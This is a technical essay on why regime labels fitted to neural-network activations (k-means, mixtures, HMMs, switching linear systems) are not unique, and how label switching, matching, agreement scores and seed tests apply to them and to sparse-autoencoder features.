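# Why regime labels learned from neural activations are not unique, and how to report them

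## Regime labels and the ways in which they are not unique

At each layer, a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, for each position in the input or output. In a large language model, each vector has thousands of entries, and one written-out answer to a mathematics problem produces a long sequence of these vectors. To make the sequence easier to interpret, researchers often fit a statistical model that sorts the activations into a few discrete classes, known as regimes or states. Each step of the answer then has a label from 1 to K, where K is the number of regimes the statistical model may use. Researchers can also name the regimes. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted four regimes to the sentence-by-sentence activations of eight language models and interpreted them as phases of reasoning,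 such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops.

A regime's name is useful only if the regime stays the same from one fit to the next, and often it doesn't. Regime numbers are arbitrary, so a second run of the same software on the same activations can give the same regime a different number. This is harmless once someone notices it. The second run can also draw the boundaries between regimes somewhere else. That changes the partition (the grouping that the labels produce, whatever the groups are called) and may overturn the conclusion.

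### Four models and the EM algorithm

Write $h_t$ for the activation at step $t$ and $s_t$ for its regime. The simplest of the four models in common use is k-means. It places K centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ and looks for the centres and labels that minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its own centre:

$$\sum_t \lVert h_t-\mu_{s_t}\rVert^2 .$$

Because only distance counts, k-means works best on round clusters of similar width. A Gaussian mixture gives each regime its own weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, and treats the density of an activation as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions:

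$$p(h_t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(h_t\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Neither model uses the order of the steps. Shuffle the sentences of an answer and both have exactly the same best fit.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) adds the order. The regime moves from $i$ to $j$ with a fixed probability $T_{ij}$, and the current regime determines the distribution $f$ of the current activation. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters of regime $k$, the joint probability of a sequence of $n$ activations and a path of regimes is

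$$p(h_{1:n},s_{1:n})=\pi_{s_1}f(h_1\mid\theta_{s_1})\prod_{t=2}^{n}T_{s_{t-1}s_t}\,f(h_t\mid\theta_{s_t}).$$

In a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), the regime determines how the activation moves. Each regime $k$ has its own linear rule for the next step, made up of a matrix $A_k$ and an offset $b_k$, plus normally distributed noise whose spread also depends on the regime:

$$h_{t+1}=A_k h_t+b_k+\text{noise}\qquad\text{whenever } s_t=k.$$

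Two activations in nearly the same place can therefore belong to different SLDS regimes if they are about to move in different directions. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted this model to language models solving problems step by step. They took the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it to a short vector with a trained encoder, and fitted the switching model to the short vectors. (In the textbook SLDS the vector that obeys the linear rule is itself hidden behind noisy measurements. Here the researchers treat it as observed, which makes the fitting much easier.)

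Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual way to fit the last three models. As Green (2018) explains in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, estimating each regime's parameters would be routine if the labels were known, and so would assigning the labels if the parameters were known, but neither is known at the start. EM therefore alternates between the two tasks.

1. Choose starting parameters, typically at random or from a quick k-means run. The random seed enters here.
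2. In the E-step, compute the probability of each regime at each step under the current parameters. For a mixture this is $\pi_k f(h_t\mid\theta_k)$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all regimes. An HMM or SLDS needs a forward and a backward pass along the sequence, since the neighbouring steps carry information about the regime too.
3. In the M-step, re-estimate every regime's parameters from all the activations, weighting each activation by its probability of belonging to that regime. For an SLDS this amounts to a weighted linear regression per regime.
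4. Repeat until the likelihood, meaning the probability density that the model gives to the data, stops rising, or for a fixed number of rounds. Harrasse and colleagues used 50.

When EM finishes, each step gets its most probable regime as its label. The standard k-means algorithm alternates in the same way, but it assigns each step entirely to one cluster. No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) points out that the optimum EM reaches depends heavily on the starting values.

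### Why renaming leaves the fit unchanged

Exchange the numbers of two regimes everywhere, in the labels and in the parameters, and the fit is exactly as good as before. This is permutation invariance, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $\sigma$ be any permutation of $1,\dots,K$. The likelihood of a mixture is

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k f(h_t\mid\theta_k).$$

If we give each regime $k$ the weight and parameters that regime $\sigma(k)$ had, each inner sum becomes $\sum_k \pi_{\sigma(k)}f(h_t\mid\theta_{\sigma(k)})$. This sum has the same $K$ terms in a different order, so $L$ does not change.

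For an HMM, relabeling also renumbers the transition matrix, so that the new $T'_{ij}$ equals $T_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$. The likelihood is the sum of the joint probability above over all $K^n$ possible paths. Each factor in the probability of the path $s_1,\dots,s_n$ under the new parameters equals the corresponding factor for the path $\sigma(s_1),\dots,\sigma(s_n)$ under the old ones. Since $\sigma$ maps the set of paths one-to-one onto itself, the two sums contain the same terms and the likelihood is unchanged. The same argument works for the SLDS if the density of each activation is its density given the previous activation. The k-means objective is also unchanged, because the distance from an activation to its centre does not depend on the centre's number.

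K distinct regimes thus have K! equally good numberings, which is 6 for three regimes, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. Collecting more data does not favor any one of them. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if the data came from an SLDS with a known K, distinct regimes and some further regularity conditions, unlimited data would determine the parameters "up to a global permutation of state labels". They offer this as a sufficient condition for interpreting regimes, and do not claim that language-model activations come from such a system. The theorem also does not guarantee that EM finds the right solution. Other proofs of this kind restrict how the regimes behave. For example, *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) assumes that regimes tend to persist and that their likelihoods differ by a consistent margin.

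The invariance holds only if the parameters change along with the labels. In one test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules fixed while shuffling the regime assignments, and one-step prediction got substantially worse. This is good evidence that the rules differ between regimes, but a rival partition with its own fitted rules could pass the same test, so the result doesn't show that the original partition is the only good one.

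Green denies that permutation invariance is a defect of the model. In his words, the labels are "artificial creatures of the choice of representation", and they serve only to pair each parameter value with its weight. The estimate of $\theta_1$ in a fitted model therefore does not estimate the $\theta_1$ of the true model, because the two models are numbered independently. A fit can instead estimate the unordered collection of parameter values with their weights. For example, the share of the data that belongs to the regime with the largest variance is well defined, but the share that belongs to regime 3 is not.

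### Label switching and the usual remedies

Statisticians ran into the practical consequences in Bayesian fitting, where a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler produces a long sequence of draws from the posterior, the distribution of plausible parameter values given the data. If the prior treats all regimes alike, every good solution appears in the posterior K! times under different numberings, and a sampler that explores properly moves among these copies. The same regime is then number 1 in some draws and number 2 in others, which is known as label switching. This matters a great deal when someone averages over the draws. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015), in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units*, remark that the K! copies hardly matter for a single maximum-likelihood fit, where any copy leads to the same conclusions.

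Averaging over draws with switching labels can make distinct components look identical. In the 1890s the biologist Walter Weldon measured the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs and suspected that they belonged to two subspecies. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, fitted a two-component mixture to these measurements. When they averaged over draws with switching labels, the two components had identical means, and every crab had a probability close to one half of belonging to either. Once the labels were made consistent across draws, the same draws gave two distinct groups.

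Using a sampler that never switches labels does not solve the problem, because a sampler stuck in one labeling could just as easily miss a solution that differs in more than its labels. Jasra and colleagues ran a standard sampler for 150,000 iterations on simulated data with four well-separated components. Its output looked clean, but it stayed in one of the 24 copies of the solution produced by relabeling. A sampler designed to make larger jumps visited 22 of them.

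The oldest remedy is an ordering constraint, which numbers the components so that $\mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_K$. The user's guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, lists it among its "hacks". Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, showed that such constraints fail in general, even in one dimension. Jasra and colleagues give an example in which a six-component mixture is fitted to the velocities of 82 galaxies. Sorting the draws by mean put the lowest component at 8.07 thousand kilometres per second and the fifth at 25.62, while a relabelling algorithm put them at 9.71 and 22.86. The components overlap, so their means cross in some draws, and sorting then gives the same label to different components.

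In many dimensions the trouble starts earlier, because vectors have no natural order. Somebody has to choose a coordinate to sort by. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026), in *CliPS*, constructed four clusters in six dimensions with these means:

| Coordinate | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
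| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The four clusters are distinct, but each coordinate takes at most two values across them. Sorting by coordinate 1 puts cluster 4 last, but estimation noise decides the order of the other three. Sorting by coordinate 2 leaves two tied pairs. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and none is an obvious choice for sorting. Principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the coordinates with the directions of greatest variance, doesn't solve the problem either, because the sign of each direction is a convention and flipping it reverses the order. Jasra and colleagues call finding a suitable constraint in multivariate problems "almost impossible".

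Relabelling algorithms avoid the choice of coordinate. After sampling, they look for the permutation of each draw's labels that makes the draws agree. Stephens's version compares the probabilities with which each observation belongs to each component. Papastamoulis (2015) describes *label.switching*, a software package with eight such methods. One especially simple method takes a good labelling as a reference and permutes every other labelling so that as many observations as possible carry the same label as in the reference. Trying all K! permutations quickly becomes infeasible as K grows, but the task is an instance of the assignment problem, which has fast exact solutions. The best known is the Hungarian algorithm, and aligning two sets of labels in this way is usually called Hungarian matching.

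Matching always returns a pairing, even when the regimes are unrelated. To check for this, Malsiner-Walli and colleagues pool the component means from all the draws, cluster them into K groups, and check whether each draw's K components fall into K different groups. If two fall into the same group, the draw can't be relabelled and they discard it. The share of discarded draws, called the non-permutation rate, was zero in the six-dimensional example. A high rate means the components overlap too much to tell apart, typically because K is too large.

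One can also skip relabelling and report only quantities that are the same however the groups are numbered. Egidi and colleagues use the probability that two observations belong to the same group. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends letting the labels switch freely and then, if a single grouping is needed, building a consensus clustering from all the samples.

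*Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) removes the copies before sampling begins. It confines the sampler to a region where the components are sorted by one parameter, so that each solution occurs there once. Hu argues for this on grounds of convergence, because on a standard three-component mixture, relabelling after sampling recovered the correct point estimates but gave no assurance that the sampler had explored the posterior. Hu states that solutions that differ by more than a renaming may remain. Sampling from the sorted region is always valid, but sorting by a parameter on which two components tie doesn't give either of them a stable name.

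Most studies of neural activations use EM or k-means, so label switching doesn't occur within a single fit. Each run ends in one of the K! copies, depending on where it started. Label switching then appears between runs, when researchers average "regime 2" over seeds or resampled data sets. One remedy, which *An Overview of Mixture Models* attributes to Geoffrey McLachlan and David Peel, is to start each refit from the original estimates, which usually preserves the numbering. But such a refit also tends to stay near the original partition and so miss any rival partition.

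### Three seeds over twelve steps

Two fits can disagree because they use different names for the same partition, because EM stopped at different local optima, because they use different values of K, or because they describe vectors from different layers or projections. Matching the labels fixes only the difference in names. In this invented example, three runs with K = 3 label the same twelve steps as follows.

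| Seed | Labels at steps 1 to 12 |
|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 |
| B | 3 3 3 3 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 |
| C | 2 2 1 1 1 1 3 3 3 3 3 3 |

The regime labels from seeds A and B differ at all twelve steps, but renaming B's regime 3 as 1, its 1 as 2 and its 2 as 3 makes them agree at every step. Skipping this renaming can produce false findings. Seed A moves from regime 1 to 2 to 3, and seed B from 3 to 1 to 2. Averaging their transition matrices without matching the labels gives transitions from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. These form a loop, although the process in both runs passes through three regimes once and never returns to an earlier one.

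Seeds A and C are different. To match them, count how many steps each pair of labels shares:

| | C: regime 1 | C: regime 2 | C: regime 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: regime 1** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: regime 2** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **A: regime 3** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Hungarian matching chooses one cell from each row and column so that their total is as large as possible. The six possible choices have totals of 8, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 0. The best choice pairs A's 1 with C's 2, A's 2 with C's 1, and A's 3 with C's 3, so the labels agree at 8 of the 12 steps. No renaming can make the other four steps agree as well, because C's boundaries fall after steps 2 and 6, and A's after steps 4 and 8.

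The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement without any matching, by looking at pairs of steps. Twelve steps form 66 pairs. A puts 18 of them in the same regime and C puts 22, and 10 pairs are together in both. If the regimes kept their sizes but their members were drawn at random, the expected number together in both would be 18 × 22 / 66 = 6. The ARI is the excess over this expectation, divided by the largest excess possible when the maximum is taken to be the average of 18 and 22:

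$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{10-6}{\tfrac12(18+22)-6}=\frac{4}{14}\approx 0.29 .$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions, whatever their labels, and about 0 for random ones. The unadjusted index is the fraction of pairs on which the two partitions agree, either by grouping the pair together or by separating it. Here it is 46/66, or 0.70, which considerably overstates the agreement.

Even the ARI overstates the agreement between sequences like these, because its baseline scatters the members of a regime over all the steps, whereas real regimes come in runs. C has three unbroken blocks, of lengths 2, 4 and 6. Of the six possible orders of these blocks, two give an ARI with A of 0.29 and the other four give 0.57, so blocks of these lengths can't score below 0.29. For regimes that persist, a fair baseline has to shuffle whole runs, or shift one sequence relative to the other, instead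 of shuffling single steps.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) asks how far knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about the other. With $H$ for entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ over the shares $p_k$ of the regimes, and $I$ for the mutual information of the two labellings, a common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A,C)=\frac{2\,I(A;C)}{H(A)+H(C)}.$$

The normalized mutual information (NMI) here is 0.52. Dividing by the larger of the two entropies instead gives 0.50, so papers should report which divisor they used. NMI is also not adjusted for chance and tends to rise with the number of regimes.

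Three further quantities describe a single labelling. Occupancy is the share of steps in each regime: one third each for A, and 4/12, 2/12 and 6/12 for C. The effective number of states turns the occupancies into one figure, the exponential of their entropy:

$$K_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective number of regimes equals K only if the regimes are equally common. Four regimes with occupancies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an effective number of about 3.6. Seed A has 3 and seed C has 2.75. Persistence is the probability that the next step has the same regime as the current one. In all three seeds, 9 of the 11 transitions stay in the same regime, so persistence is 0.82 for each, even though C assigns a third of the steps differently. Except for the list of occupancies, these summaries don't depend on how the regimes are labeled, and sorting the list by size removes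 its dependence too, but two partitions can have equal summaries and still differ.

If seed C has a clearly lower likelihood than seed A, EM stopped at a worse local optimum, and the common practice of running many seeds and keeping the best would have discarded C. If the two likelihoods are about equal, the data do not determine where the boundaries lie, and any finding that requires a switch after step 4 depends on the choice of seed.

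### A different K, a different layer

Suppose a fourth run with K = 4 returns 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 4 4. This labelling doesn't contradict seed A's, because it keeps both of seed A's boundaries and adds one that splits a regime in two. But matching can pair only three of the four regimes, so the labellings agree at only 10 of 12 steps after matching. The ARI is 0.84, and persistence drops from 9/11 to 8/11. The overlap table shows that the new labelling only subdivides a regime, which a single score cannot distinguish from a real conflict.

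Likelihood alone cannot settle K, because the best fit with more regimes is never worse. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln n,$$

where $p$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of observations. Lower is better. For an SLDS on vectors of dimension $d$, Harrasse and colleagues count $p=K(K-1)+K\big(d^2+d+d(d+1)/2\big)$. The first term covers the transition probabilities, and the bracket covers each regime's matrix, offset and noise covariance. With three-dimensional vectors and 1,000 observations, a third regime adds 22 parameters and a charge of about 152, so the log-likelihood has to rise by more than 76 to justify it.

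BIC is the same for all K! numberings of a fit, and for two different partitions that reach the same likelihood at the same K. Each point on a curve of BIC against K depends on the best optimum that EM found at that K, so the K with the lowest BIC can change with the seeds. That K, such as the four regimes that Carson and Reisizadeh chose, need not equal the number of visible clusters. Green shows a mixture of five normal distributions whose density has three peaks, and a sample of 1,000 from it looks like one cluster. Extra components may only be there to fit an awkward shape, and a model with more regimes than it needs can hold two copies of the same one without lowering the likelihood.

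Fitting a different layer changes the data. The likelihoods for two layers are densities of different vectors, so comparing them, or the BIC values computed from them, does not establish which layer has the better regimes. The partitions can still be compared if they cover the same steps, but a low ARI between layers does not necessarily mean that either fit is wrong, because the network may group the steps differently at different depths.

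Projection has the same effect within one layer. In the six-dimensional example of Malsiner-Walli and colleagues, an analyst who kept coordinates 2 and 6 would find all four clusters. One who kept coordinates 1 and 2 would find only three, because clusters 1 and 3 coincide there, and one who kept coordinates 3 and 4 would find a single cluster. Each analyst could get the same K from a hundred seeds and still disagree with the others. Researchers can rarely avoid projecting activations, because the full vectors are too large for the models they want to fit. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 directions, which held about half of the variance, so their fit would miss a regime that is distinct only in the other half.

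## What changes when only the random seed changes

Researchers can test how much a partition depends on the starting point by rerunning the fit from other random starts while keeping the data, layer, projection and K fixed. Retraining the network from another seed is a different experiment, because it changes the activations. Researchers should always run the first test, since it takes little compute, but both agreement and disagreement between the runs are easy to misread.

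### Fifty restarts on failed reasoning problems

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, ran the test on regimes that describe how language models fail. They trained four small Qwen3 models further for reasoning, then had each model attempt problems in code tracing, school mathematics and graduate science, normally ten times per problem. They clustered the 1,625 pairs of model and problem with at least one failed attempt, averaging each pair over its failed attempts.

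The features come from token probabilities, not activations. Islah and colleagues compared each trained model with its "ancestor", the checkpoint from before the extra training. For every token they computed a junction intensity, which is roughly how much more the trained model favours the chosen token than the ancestor does, relative to what is normal at that position, with negative values set to zero. Three features then describe an attempt:

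- Deformation spread is the share of tokens with a positive junction intensity.
- Junction concentration is the highest intensity divided by the average intensity.
- Junction steerability is the variance of the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, measured where the intensity peaks.

The appendices define junction intensity both as a standardised log-ratio and as a product of two signals, so anyone repeating the work would first have to find out which definition the clustering used.

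The researchers took logarithms of the last two features, standardised all three, and ran k-means with K = 4. For the published labels, they used the following starting centres instead of random ones. They first labelled whole combinations of model and task using a set of rules and a small decision tree, then used the median features of each label as a starting centre and named the resulting cluster after that label.

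To test whether these starting centres produced the regimes, Islah and colleagues reran k-means from 50 random starts and used Hungarian matching to pair each run's clusters with the published ones. They assigned 251 failed problems from a model outside the original pool, R1-Distill-Qwen-Math-1.5B, to each run's clusters and recorded which cluster received the most. In 42 of the 50 runs, this was Distributed Deformation, as in the published fit. The share of problems in the cluster that received the most in each run averaged 0.799, with a standard deviation of 0.037 and a range from 0.713 to 0.821.

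Most of the held-out model's failures fall in one cluster whatever the seed, since even the lowest share is above 70%. In about one run in six, that cluster is different from the one in the other runs. The mean share is much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, so most runs probably found nearly the same solution and a minority found another. Islah and colleagues don't give the k-means objective for the eight runs that differed, so we can't tell whether those runs were worse fits or equally good ones.

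The published share is 82.9%, which is higher than in any of the 50 restarts. Its 95% interval, 76.9% to 86.5%, comes from resampling the 251 problems while the clusters stay fixed, so it doesn't include variation between seeds. The share in the lowest restart is well below this interval. The published share also differs greatly between tasks. The dominant cluster contained 95.7% of the code-tracing failures but only 64.6% of the school-mathematics failures.

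A statistic about the largest cluster is weak evidence about the other three. The published centres below were computed on a slightly larger pool of 1,738 problems.

| Regime | Problems | Deformation spread at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Misrouting (geo-local) | 428 | 0.71 |
| Unresolved | 572 | 0.46 |
| Rank Misrouting (junction-diffuse) | 147 | 0.40 |
| Distributed Deformation | 591 | 0.21 |

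The junction-diffuse regime, with 8% of the problems, could be absorbed into neighbouring regimes in every restart without changing the reported figures. The boundary between the geo-local and Unresolved regimes could also move, and an important finding depends on it: three further attempts rescued 39.6% of the geo-local problems and 65.1% of the Unresolved ones. Computing the ARI between each restart and the published partition, over all 1,625 problems, would have tested for these changes directly. Recomputing the two rescue rates in each restart would have been even better.

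The held-out model's failures land in the Distributed Deformation cluster, presumably because they share its low junction concentration. The glossary describes this cluster as "broad diffuse deformation", yet its centre has the lowest deformation spread of the four. The held-out model's average spread is 0.90, higher than at any of the centres. K-means assigns every new point to the nearest centre, however far away, so a stable assignment doesn't establish that the held-out failures resemble the ones that formed the cluster. Islah and colleagues themselves note that this model's features are shifted relative to those of the Qwen3 models.

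### Local optima and near-ties

Restarts can produce different clusters even when the data contain obvious ones. For example, if four tight groups of equal size lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 on a line, k-means with K = 4 can still merge two of them. This happens if two of the starting centres fall in the group at 0, one in the group at 10 and one near 25. The groups at 20 and 30 are then both assigned to the last centre. Points at 20 are 5 away from it and 10 away from the next centre, so their assignment doesn't change and the algorithm stops. This bad local optimum is easy to recognise because half the points are 5 away from their centre when they could be very close to it.

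The harder case is a near-tie, in which two different partitions fit about equally well. A rectangle shows how this comes about. Spread points evenly over a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, where $a\ge b$, and ask k-means for two clusters. The mean squared distance to the centre of the whole rectangle is $(a^2+b^2)/12$. Cutting the long side in half gives two rectangles of $a/2$ by $b$, and the mean squared distance becomes

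$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{a^2}{4}+b^2\right),$$

which is lower by $a^2/16$. Cutting the short side in half instead lowers it by $b^2/16$. In a rectangle three times as long as it is wide, the first cut achieves nine times the reduction of the second.

In a square the two reductions are equal, so there are two best partitions, left against right and top against bottom. (With sides of length 1, each lowers the mean squared distance by 1/16, while a diagonal cut lowers it by only 1/18.) If one run finds the first partition and another finds the second, both have found a best partition, but they agree on only half the points after matching, and their ARI is about 0.

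If the square is stretched very slightly, to 1.01 by 1, cutting the long side in half is the better solution, but the other cut is only 1.2% worse and k-means can get stuck there. When the worse cut is tilted by a small angle, one round of k-means multiplies its slope by $2a^2/(3b^2)$, where $a$ is the long side and $b$ the short side. If $a/b$ is less than about 1.22, this factor is below 1, so the tilt shrinks and the cut returns to where it was. In longer rectangles the tilt grows until the cut reaches the better position. Restarts therefore give different cuts on a nearly square cloud, but practically always the same cut on a long one.

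Real data also has sampling noise. In a sample of 1,000 points from the 1.01 by 1 rectangle, this noise makes the "wrong" cut fit better about 35% of the time. Choosing the better of two fits on such a sample therefore depends largely on which points were drawn.

### Agreement does not show that clusters exist

The long rectangle has no clusters, because its points are evenly spread. Yet k-means splits it at the midline into the same two halves for every seed, with an ARI of 1 or very close to it. A cloud of activations that is much longer in one direction than in the others would behave the same way, and its two reproducible "regimes" would be the two ends of a continuum.

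Disagreement between seeds doesn't show that clusters are absent either. If the data form three tight, well-separated groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, K-means with K = 2 has to merge two of them, and all three ways of doing so are equally good. Seeds can then disagree because K is wrong, even though the clusters are real.

The theory of clustering stability explains both cases. If the sample is large and every run finds the global optimum, two runs can differ only when several partitions tie for best. When runs avoid bad local optima, a stability test therefore measures whether the objective has a single best solution at the chosen K. That depends on the shape and symmetry of the data, and data without clusters can also have a single best solution.

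Measures of tightness alone don't show that the data contain distinct clusters either. The silhouette of a point compares its average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Islah and colleagues report an average silhouette of 0.45 for all their failed problems and 0.58 for those that the model failed at least ten times. Points spread evenly along a line and split at the midpoint have an average silhouette of 0.63. This example differs from theirs in K and in the number of dimensions, so it doesn't show that the four failure regimes are worse than no clusters, but 0.58 can't be called high without a suitable comparison. The useful comparison is with the same procedure run on data of similar overall shape but without clusters, such as a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

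### Why the best of several seeds hides the spread

Keeping only the best of several runs is sensible for getting a good fit, but it is nearly useless for testing reproducibility because it removes the variation the test is meant to measure.

Suppose a single start on the nearly square cloud has an even chance of reaching either cut. If an analyst reports the better of ten starts, the worse cut appears only when all ten miss the better one, which has a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Fifty such reports would almost certainly all give the same cut. But the two cuts would still be nearly tied, and a fresh sample of points could reverse their order.

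The same arithmetic applies to the 50 restarts. If the 42 agreeing runs had found the better optimum, keeping only the best of ten runs would have missed it about once in 90 million attempts, and readers would not have learned that the other eight runs disagreed. Islah and colleagues reported the individual runs, which is much more informative.

A complete report lists the objective of every run and its agreement with the best run. If a run fits almost as well as the best but has a low ARI with it, the researcher should check each finding under both partitions. Refitting on fresh or resampled data also helps with near-ties, because more restarts on the same sample will only show which partition fits that sample best.

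### Sparse autoencoders and overlapping features

The largest studies of seed dependence in neural activations concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which do not assign regimes. An SAE describes each activation as a sum of a few directions taken from a very large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long vector $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

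$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the widely used TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Researchers look at the text on which a feature is active and try to describe the feature, for instance as "adverbs that express frequency".

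The features have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features, as with regimes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the smaller model Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

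The choice of threshold only partly explains why some features are unmatched. The similarities of paired features have two peaks, a high one for features with a close counterpart and a low one for features that the algorithm had to pair with something unrelated. Adding more seeds reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in no other. Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was a vague feature for characters inside words, with a similarity of only 0.10.

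Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, though they write that one might have expected these optima to have more features in common. Disagreement also depends on the method. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased that fraction. SAEs that encourage sparsity by penalizing feature strengths agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

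But when a feature has no counterpart in a second SAE, that SAE may have nothing in that part of activation space, or it may cover the same part with different directions. To separate these possibilities, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser match, in which a feature reappears in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, so several features may share a partner. A feature's stability is the fraction of the 95 other SAEs in which it reappears, and it averaged about 0.75. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 8% to 10%, depending on the experiment, reappeared in at most 5%.

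The average of 0.75 is hard to compare with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Allowing features to share a partner makes little difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matched features with one-to-one Hungarian matching. Dropping the requirement that the encoder directions agree may matter more.

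Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than stable ones. They measured this with the effective rank, which is calculated like the effective number of states but from the singular values of the decoder directions. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

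Gerasimov and colleagues used a small simulation to show how this can happen. They built a dictionary in 32 dimensions in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but the 20 features in it had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Any two non-parallel directions can be combined to reach every point in a plane, so the reconstruction error does little to determine which directions the SAE should use. The researchers present this as a possible mechanism that need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

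In GPT-2 the evidence for a shared subspace is weaker than it looks. An effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random 450-dimensional subspace captures on average 59% of the squared length of any vector in a space of 768. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap with a random baseline only in the simulation. Their classifier test is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on the directions of another, so the unstable features do come from a recognisable region.

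A regime model has to give every step exactly one label, so regimes can't be unstable in quite the same way as SAE features. In the GPT-2 study, 64 features were active at once, and an SAE could lack one without affecting what the others mean. If one regime loses steps, another gains them, so moving a single boundary changes the occupancy, the average and possibly the name of two regimes. It would therefore be misleading to say that "two of the four regimes replicated" as one says that 42% of the features did. The comparison has to cover the whole partition, as the ARI does. Two seeds may agree on which steps belong to a broad group but subdivide it differently, in which case only the group as a whole is reproducible. This is a partial analogue of the shared subspace.

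### Matched labels need a shuffled baseline

Matching produces some agreement even between unrelated partitions. In the three-seed example from the previous section, seeds A and C agreed at 8 of 12 steps after matching. If we shuffle C's twelve labels at random and pair the regimes in a fixed way, the expected agreement is 4 steps. If we match again after each shuffle, as we did for the real labels, the expected agreement rises to 6.3, and about 10% of shuffles reach 8 or more. If we instead keep C's runs intact and shuffle only the order of its three blocks, the average agreement is 9.3, so the actual 8 is below the average for unrelated labels with the same runs.

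The baseline has to include the matching step, which is easy to leave out. In *Understanding Long-Term Dynamics of Individual Metro Usage*, Wang, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted a hidden semi-Markov model, an HMM in which each regime has its own distribution of durations, to four years of travel-card data from 500 Shanghai metro users. The model had an inactive regime, fixed in advance, and four active ones, such as stable commuting and occasional use. To test the active regimes, they refitted the model to 20 other samples of 500 users. This is a more demanding test than changing the seed, because the data change as well as the fit.

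Wang and colleagues described each regime by its average travel features, typical duration and transition probabilities, and measured the distance between these descriptions. They then used Hungarian matching to pair the four regimes in each refit with the original four so that the total distance was smallest. The mean distance was 17.5 for these pairings and 34.3 for all 24 possible pairings. They calculated a p-value of 0.023 from the pooled distances.

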